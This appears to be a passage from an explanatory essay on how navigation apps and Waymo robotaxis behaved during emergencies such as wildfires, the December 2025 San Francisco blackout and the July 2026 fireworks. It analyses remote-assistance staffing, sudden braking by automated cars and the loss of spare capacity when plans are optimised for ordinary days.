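The drivers trusted the directions. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, a reporter describes following Waze towards a road into the fire zone and finding a police officer turning cars away. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) also reports that officials at roadblocks had to turn back drivers whom apps had sent there. Each of these cars took up an officer's time and occupied road space that evacuees or fire engines might have needed.

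The evidence consists mainly of official warnings, a council motion and drivers' complaints, so it doesn't show how many cars the apps diverted. In another report in the AI Incident Database, police said that not every app necessarily had the problem and that they wanted people in some areas to use the apps "with caution". By the next morning, according to a third report in the database, Waze had worked with the city to close about 110 dangerous stretches of road on its map. As in Leonia, changing the map kept the planner off roads that its own objective did not lead it to avoid. But someone has to identify each road first, and a fire can spread faster than people can do this.

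In January 2025, drivers fleeing the Palisades fire in Los Angeles got stuck in traffic, and some left their cars on the road and escaped on foot. Bulldozers then pushed the cars aside to make way for fire engines. With a fire approaching, a driver who can walk out faster than the queue moves is right to leave, but the empty car traps everyone behind it. Traffic models such as the Intelligent Driver Model can't predict this kind of blockage, because the drivers in them always stay in their cars and wait behind whatever has stopped.

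### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

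The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. According to testimony reported in The Voice of San Francisco, they operated well at first, but they sent more and more requests as the evening went on, and the remote workers fell behind. Cars stayed stopped while they waited for answers.

The fullest public account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the state regulator. It cites Waymo's count of 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or almost two for each car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some later accounts appears to count stops as cars.

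| | 20 December | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to 911, the emergency number | 3,978 | 2,785 on an average day |
| Calls to the fire department | 801 | 507 on an average day |
| Reported incidents involving automated vehicles | 42 | 6 on the previous Saturday |

The large majority of the emergency calls had nothing to do with Waymo, but its cars obstructed some of the crews answering them. One car blocked firefighters on their way to the substation, another held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire engine heading for a burning building. Dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m. because the taxis already out still had to get off the road.

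SFMTA says its figures are probably too low because staff were busy with the emergency rather than recording delays. It also concedes that the harm the cars did is hard to separate from the harm the blackout did. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car themselves, while SFMTA found at least four that crews had documented.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". An earlier incident, on a day without a citywide blackout, supports his view. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

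The design also treated each car separately. One car can safely stop on a quiet street to request remote help, but when hundreds do it, they block one another, and a remote worker may have to move one car before another can get out. According to an article from Stanford CIS, this is difficult if the remote staff also handle each vehicle independently.

### Cars that brake for no visible reason

A cautious stop can surprise people on a much smaller scale. Suppose a driver follows an automated car at 15 metres per second, with a gap of 15 metres, and both cars can brake equally hard. If the automated car brakes to a halt, the gap shrinks by the distance the driver covers before reacting. If the driver sees a pedestrian stepping into the road, she expects the car to brake and reacts in 0.8 seconds, so the gap shrinks by 12 metres and she stops in time. If the road looks clear, she may take 1.5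 seconds to react. She would then need a gap of 22.5 metres, so she would hit the automated car.

The automated car may have stopped for a real hazard or, like the cars that Dorsa Sadigh got stuck behind, for a plastic bag. The driver behind can judge only by what she sees. Human drivers mostly brake for visible reasons, so a model fitted to people following them will overestimate how quickly she reacts.

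Companies that test automated cars in California have to report collisions, and many of the reports describe another driver hitting the automated car from behind. The automated car's braking may have surprised these drivers, but the reports don't prove that it did. People also rear-end human-driven cars, and a crash report seldom establishes whether a different car would have braked at that moment. A fair comparison would need the rate of such collisions per mile in similar traffic and a record of what the automated car had detected.

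When a car is hit from behind, the law usually blames the driver behind. A company that measures safety by counting only the crashes its cars are to blame for therefore has no reason to reduce crashes of this kind. Braking earlier and more gently would give the driver behind more warning, though it would not help a driver who is looking at a phone.

### Plans without a reserve

Optimisation can make surprises more damaging by removing spare capacity that isn't needed on an ordinary day. Suppose a company has 10,000 automated cars, and each has a one in a thousand chance of requesting help in any minute. The company then receives ten requests a minute on average. If each request takes a minute to answer and the requests are independent, 20 remote workers are almost always enough, since more than 20 requests arrive in the same minute only about once in ten hours.

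A program designed to cut the cost of idle staff might reduce the team to 12, which would still keep waits short on an ordinary day. But a blackout could then triple requests to 30 a minute.

| Remote workers | Requests waiting after half an hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 540 | 45 minutes |

The company has cut its staff by 40% and tripled the wait in a blackout. Its forecast of the average was accurate, but it wrongly assumed that cars get into trouble independently of one another. That assumption matters more when the reserve is smaller. The hypothetical evacuation has the same weakness. A 12-hour plan can handle only a tenth of inland drivers leaving early, and they are likely to leave together after watching the same news.

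An optimiser will keep a reserve if its designers include blackouts in the model and penalise long waits heavily enough. But a rare event has little effect on an average score, and past data may not contain one, so the designers have to add it deliberately.

It is unclear how much spare capacity Waymo had for remote help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote operators for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. At a hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio or say when the company would have more capacity, according to the county transport authority (SFCTA, 2026). They said they adjust the supply of remote help to demand.

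### Handing control to people

During the San Francisco blackout, the safeguard of giving control to a person when a machine is unsure failed because there weren't enough remote workers to handle so many requests at once. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to govern how companies use such remote help.

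People at the scene can also take over, but slowly. According to SFMTA, a firefighter who finds an automated car in the way first tries to direct it with hand signals, then speaks to the company through the car's exterior microphone. If a remote worker can't move the car, the company may let the firefighter drive it. At the March hearing, city officials objected that this turned emergency crews into "default roadside assistance", and Waymo's representatives agreed that the city relied on crews too much for this work.

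Waymo's main remedy, which needs fewer people, is an instruction it can now send to the whole fleet in a regional outage. Cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog in the next blackout, but it also removes the check by remote staff at each junction. From 1 July 2026, a state law also requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

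Three days after that date, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. The city and Waymo had planned for the event and set up a geofence, a digital boundary to manage where the cars went. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, robotaxis still stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks couldn't get through the jam, so some cars took three to four hours to remove. The dead batteries recall Rita, where a plan for moving vehicles also hadn't allowed for how long they would stand still.

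People's reactions made little difference to the cars. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, a man stuck for two hours describes others getting out and shouting at the Waymos. Shouting or waving can persuade a human driver to reverse a metre and free a junction, but the Waymos had no drivers.

Waymo said unplanned road closures had contributed. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, adds that more people came than expected, many in their own cars. Uber's letter to the city blamed Waymo for several obstructions, but Uber has a commercial interest in how the city regulates robotaxis. The evening shows that the instructions for dark signals fixed one cause of stalled cars and left others, but for these reasons it doesn't show that human-driven taxis would have kept traffic moving.

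Reducing the number of cars in advance is a simpler precaution. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) describes a storm that Waymo had tracked and prepared for by withdrawing part of its fleet. The streets flooded, one car blocked a junction, another broke down elsewhere in the city, and the company paused its service at about 11 a.m. Far more cars were stranded in the blackout than the two stranded here, but the traffic lights kept working during the flood, so the two events are not directly comparable.

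After the fireworks, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adapt their routes during emergencies, share live data with the city and prove through testing that their cars can handle large events. SFMTA had already asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for exercises in which companies and emergency services test them together. The city could design better exercises if it knew where the cars had stopped in December and for how long. Waymo gave those details to the state regulator but claimed confidentiality, so San Francisco's emergency planners have not seen them.
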